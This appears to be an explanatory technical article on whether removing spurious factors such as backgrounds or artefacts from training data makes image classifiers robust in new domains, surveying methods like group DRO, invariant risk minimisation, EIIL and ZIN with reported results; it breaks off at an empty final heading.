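# Does removing a factor found in source data make a model robust in a target domain?

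## What does it mean to remove a factor in one dataset and rely on the result in another?

A machine learning classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" or "camel" to a photograph. Developers collect examples with correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Anything in the inputs that helps predict the labels can influence the model, even if it is unrelated to the task. If most cows in the examples stand on grass, the model may use grass to predict the label "cow".

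The difficulty appears when the model classifies other pictures. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network trained on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts fails on cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach, none of its top five labels named an animal.

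A common remedy is to find the misleading property and stop the model relying on it. Researchers do this in the data they have, the *source data*, and hope it helps in the *target domain*, where the model will be used and the data may be distributed differently. A *factor* is any property of the inputs that can vary, such as background, dialect or a mark on an image. An *intervention* is any step meant to stop a model relying on a factor. It *transfers* if the model does better on the chosen measure in the target domain with the intervention than without it.

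Beery and colleagues also measured how far accuracy can fall when the task hardly changes. They trained a classifier on animal pictures from ten motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. On images taken at those sites on days not in the training data, it mislabelled 19%. This was an *in-distribution* test, on data like the training data. At nine new sites in the same region, with the same species, it mislabelled 41%. This was an *out-of-distribution* test. When they trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping therefore helped at new sites too, but the error there was still more than double the error at familiar sites, so background is unlikely to have been the only problem. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. The improvement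 can't be attributed entirely to removing background either, because cropping also gives the model the animal's location.

### Spurious features

A *spurious feature* predicts the label in some data, but its relation to the label is not stable. This definition follows Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead uses relevance to the intended task as the criterion, and separates two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds, since waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others are accidents of data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures and would be absent from another photographer's.

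Surveys disagree on how to define a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as involving an attribute that occurs with more than one label in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a feature can match the label without exception and still be spurious. The source data then contain no counterexample that would distinguish the spurious feature from the relevant one.

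### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

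Empirical risk minimization (ERM) rewards a correct output regardless of how the model produced it. Neural networks also have a simplicity bias. When several features predict the label, training tends to settle on the easiest one to learn, and a patch of colour is easier to learn than the outline of an animal. Researchers measure interventions against a baseline trained with ERM alone.

A high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups of images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. A group is usually a combination of a label and a factor, so the two labels (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM had an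 average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) aims at that number. It requires a group for every training example and minimises the average loss of whichever group is worst off, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

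On Waterbirds, changing the formula produced only part of the improvement. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Group DRO alone reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%, and average accuracy was about four points lower than the ERM network's.

Group DRO comes with a guarantee, and the guarantee has a precise limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, write source and target as two mixtures of the same groups, with proportions $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$:

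$$P_{\text{source}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{target}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$. The expected loss in the target is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low loss in its worst group therefore has a low expected loss in the target for every choice of $\beta_g$, including one that makes waterbirds on land the majority. This guarantee assumes that each $P_g$ stays the same, so it does not apply if the target contains a group that the source lacked or if the pictures within a group change.

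The groups must also separate the data by the right factor. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained models to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs in which blond men were rare. With one group for each combination of hair colour and gender, group DRO scored 86.1% in the worst group, against 40.1% for ERM. With groups that mixed these combinations, it scored 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues designed the mixed groups to make group DRO perform badly, so the result shows that the method can lose nearly all its benefit, but not how often it does.

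### Ways to find and act on a factor

The *discovered factor* is what a person or procedure identifies in the source data. It may be an annotation on each example, a cluster of examples, a verbal description, or a direction in a representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes from an input. The discovered factor is not necessarily a *target factor*, which is one that the model's errors in the target domain depend on.

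Interventions act at different points in training:

- Reweighting gives more influence to examples in which factor and label disagree, such as waterbirds on land; group DRO is a version that adjusts the weights as training goes on.
- Data editing changes the examples, for instance by putting the same animal on many backgrounds.
- Masking covers the factor in the input, for instance by blanking out everything around the animal.
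- Adversarial training adds a second model that predicts the factor from the main model's representation, and adjusts the main model until those predictions fail.
- Erasure leaves the input alone and removes from the representation the direction that carries the factor.

Another line of work needs no named factor and instead divides the data into subsets called *environments*. Researchers assume that the relation between spurious features and labels is fixed within each environment but may differ between them. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of cow pictures show green pastures and another where 90% do. Their method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, so as to discard cues whose reliability varies. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the method depends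 on spurious links varying across the training environments while useful ones stay the same. A watermark equally common on cow pictures in both countries would appear as reliable as the animal's shape.

Methods also differ in what target data they may use. In *domain adaptation*, training includes some target data, often without labels. In *domain generalisation*, it includes none, and the model learns from one or several source domains before being tested on an unseen one (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*). Unlabelled target pictures can at least show that the cows now stand in snow. Without them, one has to assume that some statistical regularity holds in both the source and the target, and different algorithms assume different regularities (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*).

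### A constructed example

In this invented example, a classifier tells cows from camels using whichever single cue best predicts the label in its training data. The available cues are the background, a watermark and the animal's shape. A cue "agrees" with the label when it indicates the right animal. In the source, background agrees for 90% of pictures, the watermark for 85% and shape for 75%. In the target, background and the watermark each agree for 50%, no better than chance, and shape still agrees for 75%. The cues err independently of one another, and equally often for cows and camels.

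Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses background. A researcher builds a background-balanced source test, in which half the cows and half the camels stand on the other animal's usual ground, and the classifier scores 50%. The researcher then removes background completely, by whatever method, and trains again. The new classifier uses the watermark, which is the best remaining cue, and scores 85% on the balanced test.

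| Cue the classifier uses | Ordinary source test | Background-balanced source test | Worst source group (label and background) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 90% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Watermark | 85% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The intervention succeeds on every source measure that accounts for background. Balanced accuracy rises by 35 points and worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 85%, while accuracy on the ordinary test falls by five points. However, target accuracy stays at 50%. The group DRO guarantee gives no protection here. The watermark is less reliable in the target within each combination of animal and background, so the target is no longer a mixture of the source groups.

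### Four conditions for transfer

Four conditions must hold for an intervention in the source to help in the target. Each can hold partially, which may still bring some improvement, as cropping did for the camera-trap images.

1. *The discovered factor affects errors in the target.* In the example it does, since a classifier that uses background is wrong about half the target pictures. Had background still agreed with the label for 90% of them, removing it would have lowered target accuracy.

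2. *The intervention covers the form that the factor takes in the target.* A procedure that masks grass and sand does nothing about snow or a barn wall. Yang and colleagues call the task of coping with attribute values absent from the training data *attribute generalisation*. A broader term is *diversity shift*, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) explains as test data from a region of the input space that training did not reach, while the process that generates the data stays the same.

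3. *The intervention covers the way in which the factor's link with the label changes.* The link may weaken, vanish or reverse, and some leftover reliance on background that does little harm when the link vanishes does more when most cows stand on sand. This is *correlation shift*. The benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tests for it by scoring models with the original link, with no link and with an inverted one. On handwritten digits, with writing style as the misleading factor, the gains over the untreated model were largest under inversion, at about 10% for the two best methods.

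4. *The model does not move to another unreliable factor.* This is where the example fails. The intervention dealt with background alone, and training then found the best predictor among what was left.

A model's ability to handle new forms of a factor (diversity shift) is separate from its ability to handle changed links between a factor and the label (correlation shift). *OoD-Bench* (2021), which introduced this distinction, found that one kind of shift or the other dominates in most existing datasets, and that most algorithms do not perform equally well on both. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and found that the algorithms improved results only under certain kinds of shift. Good performance on reversed backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle unfamiliar backgrounds.

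A test on source data can check only part of this list. It can show whether the model still depends on the backgrounds that occur in the source, and researchers can rebalance the data to imitate a weaker or reversed link between background and label. If someone has annotated the watermarks, the test can also show whether the model has switched to relying on them. Researchers need data from the target, or firm knowledge of it, to establish which factors cause errors there, what forms those factors take and how their links with the label have changed. The source test misses factors that nobody has annotated because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. In the constructed example, the background-balanced test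 inflates the watermark classifier's score and puts it ten points ahead of the shape classifier, so a researcher who chose between them on that test would discard the only one that works in the target.

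## Can source data alone show which factor to remove?

Source data alone cannot show which factor to remove, because two settings can produce identical labelled examples and still differ in which property is spurious. Choosing between the properties therefore requires further information or an assumption, and discovery methods differ mainly in what they add or assume.

### Annotations, mistakes and clusters

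In the most direct method, annotators mark each example for attributes that might mislead a model, and researchers compare the model's accuracy across those attributes. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face. Annotation is expensive and can only reveal attributes that someone thought to include.

Other methods start from a model's mistakes. A network trained with ERM on Waterbirds relies partly on background, so many of its mistakes are on birds shown against the "wrong" background. Researchers can give such examples more weight without knowing what they have in common. One method, learning from failures, trains two models together and gives an example more weight in the second model when the first has the higher loss on it. This assumes that the first model fails because of the shortcut researchers want to remove, but a model also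 fails on blurred or mislabeled pictures.

A third approach looks for structure in the model's representation. GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), first trains a network with ERM on the ordinary labels. It then takes the activations from the last layer before the output, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters using an automatic score of how well they separate, then splits large clusters to recover small ones that the first pass missed. Finally, it trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

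There is good reason to expect clustering to work when a network is more accurate on one kind of picture within a class than on another. The network's output depends only on its representation, so if both kinds had the same distribution there, it would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two kinds are at least partly separable in the representation. This argument applies only if the gap appears in the source data. A watermark that appears on every cow picture and no camel picture causes no errors in that data, so it creates no accuracy gap.

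GEORGE raised accuracy in the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare, it raised worst-subclass accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. Group DRO with the true subclasses reached 89.3%. Much of this gap came from the clusters. In every run, some cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the representations of a large pretrained network, accuracy rose to 87.3%. On their other datasets the original representations worked better, and they left choosing between representations automatically to future work.

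On skin lesions, GEORGE found a meaningful subclass but barely improved the model's performance on it. About half the benign images showed a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also divided the benign images without a patch into distinct clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy, against fewer than 7% in each of the others. GEORGE had not been given the biopsy information, so the medical records are an independent check that the cluster was meaningful. The ERM model was also weaker on those lesions. Its area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, was 0.957 overall and 0.875 for the biopsy subclass. Training with the clusters as groups raised the biopsy subclass figure only to 0.876.

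### Comparing known environments

When the source data record where or when each example was collected, researchers can look for properties whose link with the label differs between these environments. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022) do this in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* by training a classifier in one environment and applying it in another. Suppose camels stand on sand more often in the first environment than in the second. The classifier will rely too heavily on sand, so the camels it recognises in the second environment will mostly be on sand and those it misses will mostly be on grass.

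Bao and colleagues prove a version of this under assumptions about the data. Among examples with the same label, two large batches that the classifier got right have more similar unstable features, on average, than a batch it got right and a batch it got wrong. Comparing examples with different labels would mix the difference between cows and camels with the difference between grass and sand. Their method, TOFU, uses the representation learned from these same-label comparisons to group examples in a related task.

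Invariant risk minimisation makes the comparison during training, by requiring one classifier $w$ to be optimal in every environment when applied to the representation $\Phi$. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) calls the combination of the two an invariant predictor. With $R^e$ for the risk, or expected loss, in environment $e$ and $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of training environments, the problem is

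$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(\Phi, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\Phi,\bar{w}) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}.$$

If red ink indicates the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the best classifier would give red more weight in the second environment, so no single classifier that uses red satisfies the constraint of being best in both.

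This problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice researchers replace the constraint with a penalty for each environment, $\lambda \lVert \nabla_{w} R^e(\Phi,w)\rVert^2$. The gradient $\nabla_w R^e$ measures how the risk in environment $e$ would change under a small change to the classifier. It is zero if the classifier is the best one for that environment, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

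### Inferring the environments

Many datasets have no record of environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose to construct them from the labelled examples. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$, usually with ERM.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and divide the examples into environments in which it violates the invariance constraint as badly as possible.
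3. Discard the reference model and train a new one on the inferred environments, with invariant risk minimisation or group DRO.

For the second step, each example $i$ receives a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. EIIL chooses these probabilities to make the penalty from invariant risk minimisation large:

$$\mathbf{q}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{q}} \left\lVert \nabla_{\bar{w}} \tilde{R}^e(\bar{w}\circ\tilde{\Phi}, \mathbf{q}) \right\rVert, \qquad \tilde{R}^e(\Phi,\mathbf{q}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i), y_i).$$

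Here $N$ is the number of examples and $\bar{w}$ is a multiplier on the model's output, held at 1. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, one way to maximise the violation is to put all the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and all those where it disagrees in the other. This split gives the third step the clearest possible evidence that the feature is unreliable.

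Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on coloured digits, a standard benchmark where the task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so digit shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Ink colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the training data and 10% in the test data. ERM scored 13.8% on the test data. Invariant risk minimisation scored 65.5% using the benchmark's environments, and EIIL scored 68.4% without them. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO using the true groups. On a dataset of toxic comments, the gain was smaller, from 61.6% to 67.0%. For the comments, they tuned every method's settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which still required knowing the groups in that data.

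EIIL's results depended heavily on the reference model. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, shape predicted the training labels better than colour did. ERM then learned shape and did well on the test data, while EIIL treated shape as the cue to remove and failed. EIIL worked at every level of label noise with a hand-written reference model that used only colour, but writing such a model requires already knowing which factor is spurious.

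### Why inputs and labels do not settle the choice

Bao and colleagues give the general argument using the same kind of data. Suppose colour and digit shape go together in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. Colour is the spurious feature if the task is to name the digit, but shape is if the task is to name the colour. A method that always removes colour will succeed at the first task and fail at the second, and the pictures and their labels don't show which task the researcher intends.

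Even the labels can have the same distribution in both tasks, as an example in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows. The example has two processes, each with two equally large environments. In process A, shape determines the label, apart from random noise, and the label then influences colour. In process B, shape and colour swap roles. The table shows how often each cue agrees with the label.

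| Process and cue | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape (stable) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A: colour (spurious) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| B: shape (spurious) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B: colour (stable) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

When the environments are merged, both processes produce the same distribution of data, so collecting more examples would not help. Both cues agree with the label in 63.75% of examples, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. If the environments are kept separate, the first two columns show which factor to remove.

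EIIL cannot avoid this problem, because the factor it keeps depends on which factor the reference model uses. Colour is the stronger cue in the same merged data, so suppose the reference model uses colour. EIIL then separates the examples where colour is right from those where it is wrong. Shape agrees with the label in exactly 75% of each set (63.75 out of 85, and 11.25 out of 15), so it looks stable and the final model keeps it. Keeping shape is correct for process A and wrong for process B. If the reference model had used shape instead, colour would have agreed with the label in 85% of each set, and the final model would have kept colour.

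Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. They built a second set of coloured digits using process B and tested each method on both sets. In the test data, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
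| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without the environments did badly on one of the two sets. A researcher who had seen only the first set would have concluded that EIIL solves the problem.

The example is an instance of a theorem by Lin and colleagues. They call features stable if they directly cause the label, because the relation between a label and its direct causes survives changes elsewhere in the system. They prove that whenever spurious features are present, another process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but has a different set of stable features, which includes some of the originally spurious ones. EIIL and GEORGE can still succeed on a given dataset, but only when an assumption about the data makes up for the missing information, such as the assumption that ERM learns the spurious feature first.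 Backgrounds in Waterbirds appear to fit that assumption reasonably well, but inputs and labels alone don't determine whether it holds for a new dataset.

### What extra information is enough

Lin and colleagues show that side information about each example, such as the time or place of collection, can replace a full record of environments. Their method, ZIN, uses only this side information, written $Z$, to learn a rule $\rho$ that assigns examples to environments. It chooses the rule under which the model's current features look least stable, and trains the model against that rule.

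This identifies the stable features under two main conditions. Let $H(Y \mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ the stable features and $X_s^k$ the $k$-th spurious one. The first condition is that no grouping based on $Z$ tells us anything more about the label once we know the stable features:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

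The second is that for each spurious feature, some grouping based on $Z$ exposes a change in its relation to the label:

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough to fit the label from any set of features, that adding a feature never cancels the penalty on a spurious one, and that every feature carries some information about the label that the others lack. It applies when the model selects from a list of separate features or combines them linearly. Lin and colleagues do not prove the same result for a deep network that builds its own features from pixels.

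If the first condition fails, ZIN discards features it should keep. For example, if all the cows are in one environment and all the camels are in the other, the environment reveals the label, so even the animal's shape appears unstable. EIIL can produce such a division because it can assign each training example to either environment, and Lin and colleagues list it as a case that violates the condition. If the second condition fails, the model keeps a spurious feature that looks stable under every available grouping.

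In a simulation, a stable feature was right 90% of the time throughout. A spurious feature was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN, given only the time of each example, reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 85.5% when given the true halves. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reached 57.3%, and EIIL reached 16.8%.

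The side information was less complete for real photographs. Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiles in CelebA pictures where smiling was correlated with gender, and withheld the gender annotation from ZIN. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6% when it was given one other attribute, no better than ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, including "young" and "eyeglasses". Invariant risk minimisation reached 75.0% with the gender annotation.

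Unsuitable side information helps less. When classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the target, ZIN scored 66.1% using location but only 62.5% using climate, below EIIL's 64.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate itself helping to predict what grows on the land, which violates the first condition. Choosing suitable side information therefore requires some knowledge of how the data came about, because the information must vary with the spurious features without being a direct cause or effect of the label.

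### How many environments are needed

Even with correct environments, there may be too few. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ and each example has stable features $z_c$ and environment-dependent features $z_e$, drawn from normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I).$$

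The means and variances of the features $z_e$ change from one environment to the next, while those of the features $z_c$ stay the same. The learner sees a mixture of $z_c$ and $z_e$ and has unlimited data from each environment. Let $E$ be the number of environments and $d_e$ the number of dimensions in $z_e$. If the mixture is linear and $E > d_e$, the solution to invariant risk minimisation uses only features from $z_c$. If $E \leq d_e$, the solution relies on features from $z_e$.

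In a constructed example, a classifier can use two spurious scores, one for background and one for watermark, each with a variance of 1. In the first country, the background score averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels, and the watermark score averages 1 and −1. In the second country, the averages are 1 and −1 for background and 3 and −3 for watermark. Each score alone predicts the animal better in one country than in the other, so invariant risk minimisation would reject it. But the sum of the two scores averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, with the same variance. The same classifier is therefore optimal for the sum in both countries, and the method would accept the sum as stable. If both links reverse in the target domain, the sum indicates the wrong animal.

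A third country can reveal the error. If both scores average 1 for cows and −1 for camels there, the sum averages only 2 and −2, and no other informative combination of the two scores is equally reliable in all three countries. In general, each new environment adds one equation that a deceptive combination must satisfy, and each spurious dimension adds one number that can be adjusted to satisfy the equations. With a single spurious dimension, as in the coloured digits, two environments can be enough. Photographs are likely to have many more spurious dimensions than there are environments available, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to be typical of complex data.

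Their result for non-linear mixtures is more pessimistic. They show that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments, yet match ERM on nearly all examples from an environment that is different enough. If the spurious links reverse in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. The result doesn't show how often training would produce such a predictor, but it means that a low penalty on the source environments doesn't prove the model has dropped the spurious features.

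### When a visible disparity points to the wrong factor

Many projects start from an observation such as "the model does worse on women" and then rebalance the data by sex. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They used four datasets (digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments) and arranged each so that an attribute $A$ agreed with the label in 87.5% of the training examples but was unrelated to it in the test data. The agreement was 95% in the half of the training examples with one value of a second attribute, $S$, and 80% in the other half. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs, $A$ was a pacemaker and $S$ was the patient's sex.

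For the X-ray model, someone who looked only at the source data would have chosen to remove sex, but the spurious attribute was the pacemaker. On validation data distributed like the training data, the model's accuracy differed by 11.6 percentage points between the sexes and by 5.8 points between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the test data, the gaps were 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 points for pacemakers.

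Alloula and colleagues then trained 306 models, applying four interventions with up to 15 ways of grouping the examples. Two interventions, group DRO and balanced resampling, reweighted the data, and the other two changed the model or its representation. The table shows the average results for the two reweighting methods. The second column is the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the reweighted training data and the test data. The other columns concern accuracy across the two values of $S$.

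| Groups used for reweighting | Remaining divergence | Lower accuracy of the two $S$ groups | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| $A$ | 0.527 | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| $A$ and label | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| $A$, $S$ and label | 0.000 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by $S$ did slightly worse than no intervention, even at reducing the gap between the $S$ groups. Across all four methods and datasets, it reduced overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The groupings that worked let the method give more weight to examples where $A$ and the label disagree. Grouping by $A$ alone doesn't do this, because giving all the pacemaker images more weight leaves the proportion of them that show disease unchanged. (The two methods that don't reweight generally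 did best with groups based on $A$ alone.) Adding $S$ to the successful grouping helped a little more because 80% of the examples without the spurious link came from one $S$ group.

Zhou and colleagues use a simple example to show that groups can be useless even when they contain the necessary counterexamples. Each data point is a pair (attribute, label), and both values are either 0 or 1. In the first group, a quarter of the pairs are (0, 0), a quarter are (0, 1) and half are (1, 1). In the second, half are (0, 0), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (1, 1). The attribute and label agree in 75% of each group, so no weighting of the two groups changes that rate.

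Some imprecision in the groups did little harm. Splitting the useful groups more finely made no significant difference, and group DRO and resampling still beat ERM when Alloula and colleagues made half the group labels wrong. The remaining divergence correlated strongly with test performance (0.73 to 0.97). But calculating that divergence requires knowing the target distribution, which Alloula and colleagues knew because they had constructed it. Their experiments also cover only one kind of bias, a spurious link that disappears in the target. They advise investigating the cause of a disparity first, and not intervening if the available attributes might be unrelated to it.

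### What the name of a factor establishes

Clusters and directions don't have names, so a person or a model has to describe what the examples show, such as "waterbirds on land". A common procedure uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to caption the images a classifier gets wrong. A language model then generates phrases that fit those images better than the other images, and the procedure ranks the phrases by how well they match. Researchers name features inside language models in a similar way.

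A name for a group of examples is a hypothesis about what they share and what affects the classifier. In every run, GEORGE found a cluster that contained at least 91% of the images of waterbirds on land, but those images might make up only 19% of the cluster. The name "waterbirds on land" could therefore be wrong for about four out of five images in it. A name that fits every image may still describe something that merely accompanies the real cause. Checking the name against new images, or asking people whether it fits, tests whether it describes the images but not whether what it describes affects the classifier.

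The experiments by Alloula and colleagues imitate a real case. Researchers noticed that a model for diagnosing chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex, and "sex" was the natural name for the factor. Neither balancing the data by sex nor manipulating the regions of the X-ray that differ between men and women closed the gap. Later work found that the two sexes had chest drains and ECG wires in different proportions, and that the model used these as signs of disease. When the researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, accuracy was equal for both sexes.

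Editing the named property is a more direct test. If the name is "chest drain", researchers can digitally remove the drain from some X-rays, add one to others, and check whether the predictions change in the expected direction. Edits of similar size elsewhere in the image serve as a control, since the model may react to traces of the editing. If only the drain edits change the predictions, the model depends on the drain or on something else those edits altered. If the drain edits don't change the predictions, either the name is wrong or the edits left enough of the drain for the model to detect.

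A successful edit shows what the model uses, but not whether the drain is a reliable sign in the target domain. In this case, medical knowledge can answer that question. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a drain is the common treatment for a collapsed lung, and that the patients who matter most for a diagnostic model are those who don't have a drain yet.

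## Does the removal still work when the factor looks different in the target?

Removal often works less well when the factor looks different in the target, but few experiments test this, and none separates the effect of the factor's appearance from that of other differences between source and target. For example, a model trained to ignore one clinic's rulers has only learned to ignore rulers with particular colours, markings and positions, so another clinic's rulers may still affect its predictions.

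### Artefacts in pictures of skin lesions

Pictures of skin lesions often contain things unrelated to the disease, such as a ruler beside a mole. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, trained networks to tell melanoma from benign lesions and tried to stop them relying on seven such artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches on the skin. The 12,360 training images came from ISIC2019, a public collection. The artefact labels came from classifiers trained on a smaller, annotated collection, so some were probably wrong.

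Bissoto and colleagues divided ISIC2019 to expose reliance on artefacts, so that most artefacts were associated with one diagnosis in the training images and the other in the test images. In the most biased version, the correlation between dark corners and the diagnosis was 0.36 in training and −0.44 in testing, and for rulers it was 0.35 and −0.34. The correlation for gel bubbles did not reverse and was about 0.05 in both.

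Their procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the training images into environments, each containing one combination of artefacts and one diagnosis, such as melanomas with a ruler and dark corners. Seven artefacts allow $2^7 = 128$ combinations, or 256 with the two diagnoses, and over 90 of these contained images.
2. Train a network with group DRO, using the environments as groups.
3. In the test images only, outline the lesion, replace everything outside it with random coloured pixels, and enlarge the lesion to fill the frame. They call this step NoiseCrop.

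The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the most biased test, where 0.5 is chance.

| Training method | AUC, original test images | AUC, noise backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 | above 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement was possible without changing the training. The ERM network must have learned useful features of the lesions, because it did well once the artefacts were gone. Group DRO scored below ERM when the training data were less biased, as one would expect of a model that no longer used cues that still worked.

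These test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the rulers and ink marks looked alike in both. Bissoto and colleagues therefore tested on four other collections. Two contain dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, as ISIC2019 does. The other two contain ordinary clinical photographs.

| Test collection | Images | Group DRO alone, compared with ERM | Group DRO with noise backgrounds, compared with ERM |
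|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 dermoscopic | Better at every level of training bias | Worse |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 531 clinical | Not discussed separately | Consistently better |
| Derm7pt-Clinical | 839 clinical | Better when training bias was high | Worse |
| Derm7pt-Dermoscopic | 872 dermoscopic | No gain | Worse |

Bissoto and colleagues then checked which artefacts each collection contained. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink marks, both of which resemble artefacts in the training data. The Derm7pt collections have only occasional dark corners and a different style of ruler. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to avoid the known artefacts rather than to rely on medically meaningful features.

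### How well the explanation fits

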